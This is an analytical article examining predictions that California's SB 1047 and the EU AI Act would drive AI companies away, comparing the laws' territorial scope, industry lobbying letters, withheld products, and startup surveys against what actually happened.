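# Claims that California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act would drive AI companies away

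## The two laws and the predictions that companies would leave

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to take safety measures. The state legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. While legislators were working on the two texts, companies, investors and some politicians warned that the rules would push AI development out of California and Europe.

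The predictions that companies would leave bear on what may be called the underground-development objection. This is the argument that a ban on frontier AI (the most capable models of their time) would move the work to secret projects, or to countries and companies that do not comply, rather than stop it. Neither law was a ban, but opponents of both made a milder version of the same prediction, which can now be compared with what happened.

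### What the laws required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that trained such a model further ("fine-tuning") also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar minimums would have changed only with inflation.

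Most of the duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A "full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model could cause "critical harm", precisely enough that an outsider could check whether the developer had followed it. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and a report to the state attorney general within 72 hours of any safety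 incident.

The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

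The AI Act is much broader. Some of its rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots and AI agents. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) describes these providers' transparency and copyright obligations. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". They must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control, cyber offence and weapons-related incidents among them.

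The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, which it defines largely by their use, for example in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, critical infrastructure or as components of medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main requirements as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy, and a formal assessment of conformity with the rules. A small firm that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore have substantial duties under the AI Act even if it never trains a large model, while SB 1047 would not have applied to it. When opponents of the two laws speak of "startups", the word covers companies in very different legal positions.

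### Four different predictions

People who warned that companies would "leave" had at least four things in mind, often in the same paragraph:

- A company moves its seat, meaning its headquarters or the place where it is incorporated.
- Research moves: the staff and the training of models go elsewhere, whatever the company's official address.
- A company stays where it is but withholds a product from the regulated market.
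- Founders or investors choose another place from the start.

Any one of these predictions can come true without the others. A company can reincorporate in another state without moving any engineers. Withholding a product deprives local customers of it but doesn't change where it is made. When a founder sets up in London instead of Berlin, no company leaves Berlin, so researchers can detect an effect only by estimating how many companies Berlin would otherwise have had. The underground-development objection depends on where research and investment take place. If a chatbot is withheld from the European market, Europeans lose access to it, but its developer is no more hidden than before.

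### The warnings in Europe

The most widely reported threat came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On 24 May 2023, on the sidelines of a panel in London, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would stop operating only if it could not. Altman said there were "technical limits to what's possible". He was worried about the draft's category of high-risk systems, which at that stage might have included large models such as GPT-4 regardless of their use. In the same conversation he called the law "not inherently flawed".

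The threat lasted two days. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained", and on 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn and noted that Altman had told Reuters he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back".

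Altman had described withholding OpenAI's service from Europeans while its headquarters and research stayed in San Francisco. Nobody had changed the draft between the Wednesday and the Friday, so the reversal shows how weakly Altman was committed to the threat and very little about what the law would cost. The final Act also differed from what he had feared, because it gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk.

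On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives of European businesses sent the EU's institutions an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), about the version of the Act that the European Parliament had adopted two weeks earlier. They objected above all to its treatment of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. They said the rules would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They warned that such regulation "could lead to highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and to investors "withdrawing their capital" from European foundation models and European AI in general. This, they wrote, would create a critical productivity gap between Europe and the United States.

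This is a prediction about investment and, more vaguely, about relocation. The signatories did not specify whether "activities" meant a head office, a laboratory or a sales team. They also said only "could", and none of them committed to moving anything. Many were in no position to do so. The heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Dr. Oetker signed, for example, but their companies stood to use foundation models more than to build them, so they were in effect predicting what others would do. The three founders of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, also signed, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Mistral had a real choice of where to work, so its founders' signatures are more informative than most, although they did not say they planned to move.

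TNW's *European companies hate the EU's new AI rules* (2023) reported that the signatories supported some regulation, including mandatory safety testing of new systems, standard labels and a duty of care in developing models. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could adapt them. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the drafting of the Act in Parliament, replied that the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted "on the stimulus of a few" with a vested interest.

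Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Fortune that large companies have "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, while small new firms might "think twice of either doing anything, or doing it in Europe". He was predicting founders' choices, and he expected the burden to fall on companies so small that their departure would get little news coverage.

### The warnings in California

In June 2024 a coalition of policy organisations, which had no AI businesses of their own to move, told Senator Wiener that the cost of complying with SB 1047 could drive businesses out of California and discourage new ones from forming there. The coalition added that California depends heavily on capital gains taxes, so even a small shift of AI startups to other states could hurt its budget. Later critics mostly dropped this fiscal argument.

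Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had more at stake, since the venture capital firm then held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Its letter to Wiener on 2 August contains all four predictions. The firm based the one about research on the shutdown requirement. It argued that developers would have to build in a "kill switch" before training, when they could not yet be sure whether the bill would cover the model, and that hackers might exploit the switch. It therefore thought it likely that developers would "choose to develop their products outside of California". It also warned that companies might move their headquarters, writing that the bill "threatens to be another government decision that pushes tech companies out". The firm expected less investment in AI and described California as a hard place to start a business. It also said it was not far-fetched that developers might not offer their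 products in the state, citing AI products that Apple and Meta were keeping from the EU.

However, the firm did not write that it would invest elsewhere or that any company in its portfolio intended to move. Its evidence on relocation consisted of older cases, including the moves to Texas by Tesla and "HP" (actually Hewlett Packard Enterprise). Both companies announced their moves years before the bill existed, and according to the newspaper headline the firm cited, Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to save costs and recruit talent. These cases show that technology companies sometimes leave California, but they do not show that a safety protocol would make them leave.

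The firm also gave weak evidence that the bill would hit startups. It argued that even young AI companies routinely exceed the $100 million threshold, because many have raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted the cost of the computing power used to train a particular model, and a company can raise several hundred million dollars without spending $100 million on one model. The firm had a stronger argument that training was using more computing power every year, so more models would cross the bill's threshold for computing operations, though the dollar minimum would still have excluded the cheaper ones.

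On 15 August Wiener amended the bill in response to industry advice. According to Bustamante's summary of the bill's passage, the amendments removed a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, both of which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked. The firm had also read the shutdown duty as covering models outside the developer's control, a reading the final text rules out. The bill that Newsom received therefore no longer contained some of what was supposed to drive developers away. The firm's further argument, that the bill would not bind developers outside California, is a separate legal question.

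Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener on 7 August as the ranking member of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models off the Californian market, but offered evidence only for the second prediction, citing Meta's decision to keep an advanced model out of Europe. Lofgren also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if the law held developers liable for what others did with the models. That would mean withholding the models from everyone, not only Californians, and would not involve relocating. Most of the letter is about other matters, chiefly Lofgren's view that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support legal duties.

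OpenAI (2024) sent its own letter on 21 August, after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, quoted Lofgren's sentence with approval and predicted that the bill would lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave for places with better prospects. This is a prediction about where research happens and where founders settle. Kwon made it without qualification and cited no figures or survey. Kwon did not write that OpenAI would move or that it would withhold a model from Californians. The company mainly asked for federal rules in place of state ones, arguing that risks from weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security.

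### What Newsom said

On 17 September 2024, before deciding whether to sign the bill, Newsom spoke of its possible "chilling effect" on AI development at a conference held by the software company Salesforce in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), adding that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a profound impact on the state's competitiveness. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that he saw the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". These remarks are the closest Newsom came to the opponents' prediction that companies would leave, but they are about California losing its lead, which could happen even if no company left.

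Newsom also seems to have been undecided until late. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), the governor described SB 1047 as one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains no claim that companies would leave. Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and credited this to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved equally or more dangerous. The economic worry is limited to half a sentence about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in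 favor of the public good".

Newsom sided with Wiener against OpenAI on whether a state should act at all. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote in his veto message, "especially absent federal action by Congress", provided that it rested on evidence. He is unlikely to have written that if he was convinced that a state law would drive AI companies out of California. The lobbying about departures may have influenced him in private, but the veto message does not prove that it did, much less that the predictions were right.

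### What became law

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they have taken account of national and international standards and industry best practices. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties. Newsom said at the signing that California had shown it could regulate while "the growing AI industry continues to thrive".

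SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, the 2024 bill. It relies mainly on disclosure, and it neither requires a shutdown capability nor bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes both changes as concessions to opponents. A startup with a costly model and few sales is therefore exempt from the heavier duties, which addresses one of Andreessen Horowitz's main complaints. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. If companies have stayed in California under SB 53, that is only modest evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

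The AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its prohibitions on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026), but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), most providers of the most advanced models had signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules by the time enforcement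 began.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. Days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed the start to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Companies may already have acted in anticipation of these duties, but none has yet had to comply with them, so the prediction that they would drive small European firms abroad has not been fully tested.

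## Whether moving away would have escaped the laws

A law gives a company a reason to move away only if moving would free the company from it. That depends on whether the law's territorial scope is based on where companies work or where they sell. Wiener and his opponents disagreed about which kind of law SB 1047 would have been.

### Whom SB 1047 would have bound

Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (11 August 2024) answered Lofgren's warning that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Wiener wrote that the bill's duties depended on whether a developer did business in California, not on where it was located. A developer could avoid them only by doing no business in "the fifth largest economy in the world". He added that opponents had made similar predictions about earlier laws, including the state's data privacy law, and had always been wrong.

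Dario Amodei, chief executive of the San Francisco AI developer Anthropic, said more bluntly that talk of moving headquarters was "just theater" and "negotiating leverage", because the bill applied to doing business or deploying models in California. He was speaking in an interview released on 29 August, the day the legislature finished passing the bill, as Econ 102's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024). Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, quotes the remark and places it at 55:13. Anthropic had a stake in the bill and had proposed amendments to it. By then, the company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

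Andreessen Horowitz had already rejected this reading in its letter to Wiener of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It argued that nothing in the bill required a developer to have customers in California or any other connection with the state. Because courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its territory, the firm concluded that the bill would bind only developers in California, who could escape it by moving out.

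The firm was right about the wording. It was commenting on an earlier draft, but the California Legislature's final text also defines a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", including costly fine-tuning. A "person" can be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group, based anywhere. The ban on releasing a dangerous model covers "commercial or public" use and does not specify a location. The closest thing to a territorial limit is in the definition of critical infrastructure, which covers only systems whose loss would do serious harm "in the state". Neither the definition of a developer nor the duties include Wiener's test of doing business in California, although legislators had written such a test into the state's 2018 privacy law.

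Moving out of California would not necessarily have freed a developer from SB 1047. Read literally, the definition would cover even a company in Seoul with no Californian customers, though a court would almost certainly have read it more narrowly. The presumption that Andreessen Horowitz relied on concerns where conduct takes place. A company that trains a model in Texas is acting outside California, but it acts inside the state when it offers the model to Californians. A court might therefore have released a relocated company from the duties that applied before training, such as the shutdown capability and the written protocol. It could still have enforced the ban on unsafe release, and the risk assessment required beforehand, against any company that offered its model in California.

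Amodei's remark was about headquarters, and it was right on either reading of the bill. If the bill applied to business done in California, the location of a company's head office was irrelevant. If it applied to conduct in California, a company would have had to move its training, and perhaps the researchers who run it, which costs far more than reincorporating. Lawyers could also have argued for years about whether a model is trained where the engineers work or where the chips are. Moving the work on paper to an out-of-state subsidiary would also have been risky, because the bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would have frustrated the recovery of penalties.

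Andreessen Horowitz warned in its letter that developers might withhold products from Californians, which is also hard to reconcile with its legal argument. If the bill bound only developers located in California, withholding products would not have freed those that stayed, and those that left would not have needed to do it.

### What the US Constitution allows

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against such trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would violate this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

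The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2023. California voters had banned the sale in the state of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa. The court let the law stand. It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. California may set conditions for selling to Californians, even if a seller based in another state can meet them only by changing what it does there.

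This helps Wiener more than Andreessen Horowitz, which quoted the ruling for the principle that a state's power stops at its borders. But the firm also pointed out that a majority of the justices had kept an older test, under which a court weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". A judge who took the risk of mass casualties seriously would have been unlikely to agree that the benefits were so small.

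The pork case only partly supports Wiener's position, because the law in that case regulated sales in California. SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, even if the developer never sold the model. The ruling gives less protection to a California rule about training in Texas than to one about models offered in California. A sentence limiting the duties to models trained or offered in California would have removed most of the doubt. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to settle the question.

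### The AI Act follows the product

Article 2 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A recruiter in Toronto who uses software to rank applicants for an employer in Berlin can therefore come under the Act without selling any software in Europe.

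Mistral's founders, who signed the 2023 open letter, would not have escaped the EU AI Act by moving to California if they kept selling to French companies. They would probably also have had to appoint a representative in the EU, as providers based outside it generally must, with an exception for some open-source models.

Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests of systems in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris can train a model, experiment with it and abandon it without meeting most of the Act's requirements. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before release. Anyone planning to sell in Europe also has to keep records during training, because the documentation due at release must describe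 how the provider trained the model.

The AI Act covers far more companies than SB 1047 would have, but it gives them less reason to move their research. A French developer whose customers were all American could avoid most of a provider's duties under the Act without leaving France. But a Californian developer with no customers in California would have had to start complying with SB 1047 before its first training run.

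### What a company would gain by moving

An example with invented numbers shows how much territorial scope matters. Suppose a company is based in a place that adopts a new AI law, and it earns $500 million in profit from sales there. Complying would cost $20 million, and moving away would cost $100 million. All the sums cover the same period, and no other place has such a law.

Now suppose the law bans frontier AI. To comply, the company must give up a frontier business that earns $2 billion from customers elsewhere, but the $500 million comes from other products, which remain legal. A ban tied to location forbids frontier development in that place, while a ban tied to sales closes the local market to any company that develops frontier models anywhere. The table shows the company's loss, in millions of dollars, compared with having no law.

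| Choice | Safety rules tied to sales | Safety rules tied to location | Ban tied to sales | Ban tied to location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Move and keep selling | 120 | 100 | 2,100 | 100 |
| Stay and withhold | 500 | 520 | 500 | 2,500 |

Under safety rules the company complies in both cases. If the rules are tied to sales, moving is never the better choice, because the company would pay to move and still have to comply. It would withdraw from the market if complying cost more than $500 million. If the rules are tied to location, moving is the better choice once complying costs more than $100 million.

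That second threshold is much lower for a founder who has not yet hired anyone. Choosing Austin over San Francisco may cost almost nothing, so even a small burden tied to location could change the founder's choice. A burden tied to sales would be the same in both cities. The dispute over SB 1047's wording therefore mattered more for new companies that expected to train models above the cost threshold than for OpenAI or Google.

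Under a ban, the company no longer complies. If the ban is tied to location, the company moves, losing $100 million instead of the $2 billion it would lose by complying. If the ban is tied to sales, the company gives up the local market and continues its research where it is. A real ban would probably cover both development and sales, so the company would have to move and stop selling locally, at a total cost of $600 million, which is still far less than $2 billion. Complying would become the cheapest choice only if leaving cost more than the frontier business was worth, for instance because other large markets had adopted the same ban or no other country had enough computing power.

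A company that stays and does $20 million of safety work may therefore still leave under a ban, so its decision to stay is no evidence of how it would respond to a ban.

### The products that Meta and Apple withheld

A company can hold back one product and keep selling the rest, at a much smaller loss than in the example, where it withholds everything. Meta and Apple both held back individual products in the EU in mid-2024. Andreessen Horowitz called the two cases particularly concerning for California because SB 1047 resembled the AI Act in important ways, but neither company had blamed the AI Act.

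In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, in the EU, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. It had sent more than two billion notifications offering users a way to opt out, but in June it was ordered to pause the training and then received dozens of questions from privacy regulators. Meta still planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, and said regulators there had created less uncertainty.

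The British comparison does not by itself rule out the AI Act as Meta's reason for withholding models from the EU, because the Act does not apply in the United Kingdom either. Meta's text-only models are better evidence. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta made the Llama 3.1 family available in the EU. According to figures that Andreessen Horowitz cited, training the largest model in the family took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, over three times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If Meta had been avoiding the Act, it would have had the most reason to withhold this model. But the Act's duties for such models were still a year away, so the release shows only that Meta was not yet worried enough to withhold it.

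Meta later relented in part, bringing a text-only version of its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025. But its licences for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta's licence thus gave a French startup that wanted to build on Llama 4 a reason to move its head office abroad.

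In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back two products from EU users: Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) rather than the AI Act. The DMA is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with theirs, and Apple argued that complying with this requirement could endanger its users' privacy and security. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones and iPads in spring 2025, so most of these features were delayed by several months.

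The dispute returned in June 2026, when Apple introduced a new version of its voice assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* said the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU because regulators had accepted none of the company's proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that the EU blamed Apple in turn. In August the Commission published its own account, which Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) found quite different from Apple's. A call on 30 June between Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had not resolved the dispute. In October, Godard's *iPhone, iPad, Mac* (2026) still listed Siri AI and iPhone Mirroring among ten features missing in the EU.

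Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers and Vision headsets. The AI Act treats an assistant the same way on a phone as on a laptop, but the DMA's strictest rules apply only to platforms the Commission has designated, which include the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's.

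## What forecasts, surveys and interviews found

Opponents of the two laws rarely cited research when they predicted that companies would leave. The exceptions are an economic study of SB 1047 and several surveys of European startups. A later set of interviews covered European founders who had already moved.

### The Encina study of SB 1047

The economics consultancy Encina Advisors completed *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a set of six slides, on 12 August 2024, about two weeks before the legislature passed SB 1047. The slides conclude that "substantial portions" of the California industries related to AI will shut down or leave the state because of the bill.

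Encina did not disclose who paid for the study. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, published it. The Chamber, which was leading the business coalition against the bill, publicised the conclusion on 21 August in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

Most of the slides describe California's lead in AI, such as the Bay Area's 52.6 percent share of worldwide investment in AI startups in 2023. Encina inferred that California "has the most to lose" from bad regulation. That may be true, but the size of an industry is not evidence of how likely it is to leave.

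Only one slide deals with what the bill would do. Encina argued that startups could not be sure the $100 million threshold exempted them, because it was unclear whether researchers' salaries or data costs counted towards it. It took this argument from an interview that Andreessen Horowitz had published in June. The final bill removed the uncertainty by counting only computing power. For established companies, Encina cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other models with strings of unintelligible text. If such attacks work on every model, a developer may be unable to affirm that its model poses no unreasonable risk. This is a real difficulty with the bill, but Encina concluded from uncertain liability alone that the industry would close or leave. It did not estimate compliance costs or how many companies the bill would cover, build a model,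 or compare the bill with earlier laws.

Encina wrote that companies "will" leave over SB 1047, but it did not estimate the loss, which it said was difficult to quantify because the industry was so young. It had given figures in 2022, when it analysed several bills that the Chamber had labelled "job killers". According to CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*, those estimates ranged from about 2,100 jobs for a bill on publishing pay data to as many as 1.02 million for a 32-hour working week.

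Some of the figures are also wrong or misleading. Encina described a rise in California's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when it is about 132 percent, and CalChamber repeated the mistake. The error understates the growth, so it didn't help the opponents' case, but it suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic. Encina also put the state income tax from one "AI-related industry" at $1.86 billion, but used the official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic but also many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. On one slide, the Bay Area's share of the country's AI job postings is 59 percent, while the share for all of California is 15.31 percent. The two figures come from different data firms, but Encina did not explain the gap, and CalChamber repeated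 only the higher figure.

Encina thought other American states would be the most attractive destinations, because they already had technology centres and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. It did not consider whether SB 1047 would still apply to companies that moved there.

### What European startups said they would do

In autumn 2022 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 startups and other AI developers in six EU countries and, separately, 15 venture capital firms. Its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) found that 16 percent of the startups were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU.

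The questionnaire listed "Shutdown" and "Relocation" as separate answers, but appliedAI's summary and discussion give only the combined share. The share considering a move was therefore at most 16 percent and may have been much smaller. Even the combined figure is uncertain, because the main text gives it as around 12 percent. Respondents could choose several answers, and the 113 firms apparently gave 142 answers in total. If 18 of those were "Shutdown" or "Relocation", that would be 16 percent when divided by the number of firms but 13 percent when divided by the number of answers, which may explain most of the discrepancy.

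appliedAI recruited respondents through national AI associations, such as Germany's KI Bundesverband and AI Sweden. It acknowledged that the sample was only part of a population it could not measure, and that it did not know how well respondents understood the Act. About a third had not looked into it before the survey. The report refers to the fourth compromise draft, which legislators went on to change considerably. Between a third and a half of the startups thought their main product would count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. Any that were mistaken were reacting to duties they would not have had.

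The answer options were also poor. The one labelled "Neutral impact" described compliance costs as outweighing the benefits, which is a negative view. Respondents said whether they would relocate before reading, in another question, that providers outside Europe must also comply when they sell there. The law firm Burges Salmon added this caveat when it reported the 16 percent figure in *EU AI Act how will startups be impacted*.

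Companies could drop high-risk products rather than relocate or shut down. One healthcare startup was developing software to warn intensive care staff of rising pressure in a patient's brain. It already faced certification costs of €300,000 to €400,000 and a wait of about a year under the EU's medical device rules. Its founder told appliedAI that the AI Act made the company seriously consider dropping such high-risk work and concentrating on its other business, AI for music and other creative arts. Doing so would deprive patients of a useful product but keep the company in Europe. Of the 15 investors, nine said they would focus on low-risk systems and two on high-risk ones.

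One investor said their firm had made its first investment in a significant high-risk AI startup from the EU and decided to "flip it to the US" because of the risk of such regulation. In a flip, founders create a new parent company abroad, and the original company becomes its subsidiary. This account is better evidence than a multiple-choice survey answer, but it concerns one unnamed startup, and the investor did not say whether any engineers moved.

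Two years later, the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center Europe surveyed startups in 11 Central and Eastern European countries. Its report, *The impact of EU Data strategy regulations on CEE startups* (2024), gives no sample size, but nearly all its percentages are multiples of 1/22, so there were probably 22 respondents. The 27.3 percent who had considered avoiding the EU market would then be six companies. The survey covered six EU laws together, including the AI Act, the GDPR and the DMA, and respondents named the GDPR as their main difficulty.

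Most of the companies had complied without considering relocation. One wrote that new AI rules limited its access to tools and that it was "moving out of the EU to stay competitive". None of the AI Act's main duties applied yet in November 2024, so this company was probably complaining about products that other companies had withheld, or about rules it expected.

### The transatlantic comparison

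A larger survey in 2025 compared small technology companies in the EU and the United Kingdom with American ones. The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 companies online for ACT | The App Association, a trade group that wants lighter rules. In the Semafor article *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Jones (2025) reported that nearly 60 percent of the European companies had experienced delays because of regulation, compared with 44 percent of the American ones. About a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mostly because of requirements on data handling and safety checks.

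American companies reported regulatory delays even without a general federal AI law. European rules might explain only the difference of about 14 percentage points, and that difference cannot be attributed to the AI Act. The association combined British companies with those in the EU, although the United Kingdom has no such law, and it blamed the GDPR and the DMA as well as the AI Act. Its published findings cover delays, features and costs, but not how many companies planned to move.

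The App Association also estimated that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year, and led its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, with that figure. Most of this is money that firms supposedly failed to save because they got new AI models late. The association multiplied typical operating costs of $1.75 million a year by the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the share that face delays (60 percent), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (an assumed 50 percent) and the share that workarounds cannot recover (70 percent). The result for a 12-month delay is about $313,000. But the calculation leaves out how much AI saves. The median saving in the same survey was 8.9 percent of costs, and including it would reduce the $313,000 to about $28,000.

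### How much weight stated intentions can bear

Founders lose nothing by saying in a survey that a law may drive their company abroad, and saying so may help weaken the law. Investors in AI startups have the same interest. The organisations running these surveys were not neutral either. appliedAI used its results to call for fewer systems to be classed as high-risk, and the App Association used its own to warn American lawmakers against following Europe.

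The answers can still show what worried companies. In 2022 startups rated data governance and risk management as the hardest high-risk requirements and record keeping as manageable, and they had little reason to invent that order. Answers that went against the respondents' interest also deserve more weight, such as those of the roughly 16 percent in appliedAI's survey who expected the Act to benefit them. Half of the 63 startups that estimated their compliance costs gave a figure within the official range of about €160,000 to €330,000. The questionnaire had just shown them the official estimates, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

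The Act's full effect could exceed the 16 percent, because someone who had decided against founding a company, or had founded it in London, would not have been on a German AI association's mailing list. These are the people Georg Ringe thought the Act might deter. Each survey also questioned its respondents only once, so none can show how many of the companies that considered moving later did so.

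### Why companies that moved had done so

The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) avoids part of this problem by studying companies that had already left. The bank, the EU's public lender, commissioned the consultancy EY to carry out the study in partnership with the European Commission. EY contacted 440 companies in digital and deep technology, biotechnology and clean technology, and interviewed founders or executives from 91. Its findings cover 71 of these companies, most of which had started in the EU and moved at least partly abroad within the previous 15 years. EU residents had founded some of the others abroad. The United States was the destination for 55 and the United Kingdom for 13.

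Access to large markets and access to funding were the main motives for moving, in every sector and at every stage of growth. Founders described the United States as one big market whose customers buy new technology early, and its investors as willing to invest larger sums. The most important immediate trigger was investors' preference for companies based in the United States, ideally incorporated in Delaware. Eleven companies told EY that investors had explicitly asked them to relocate, and others moved because they expected the same request in a later funding round.

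Founders' other frequent motives included regulation, talent and support networks. But they used "regulation" to mean much more than technology law. They complained of 27 different national systems, monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory visits to a notary and the difficulty of dismissing staff, none of which would change if the AI Act were repealed.

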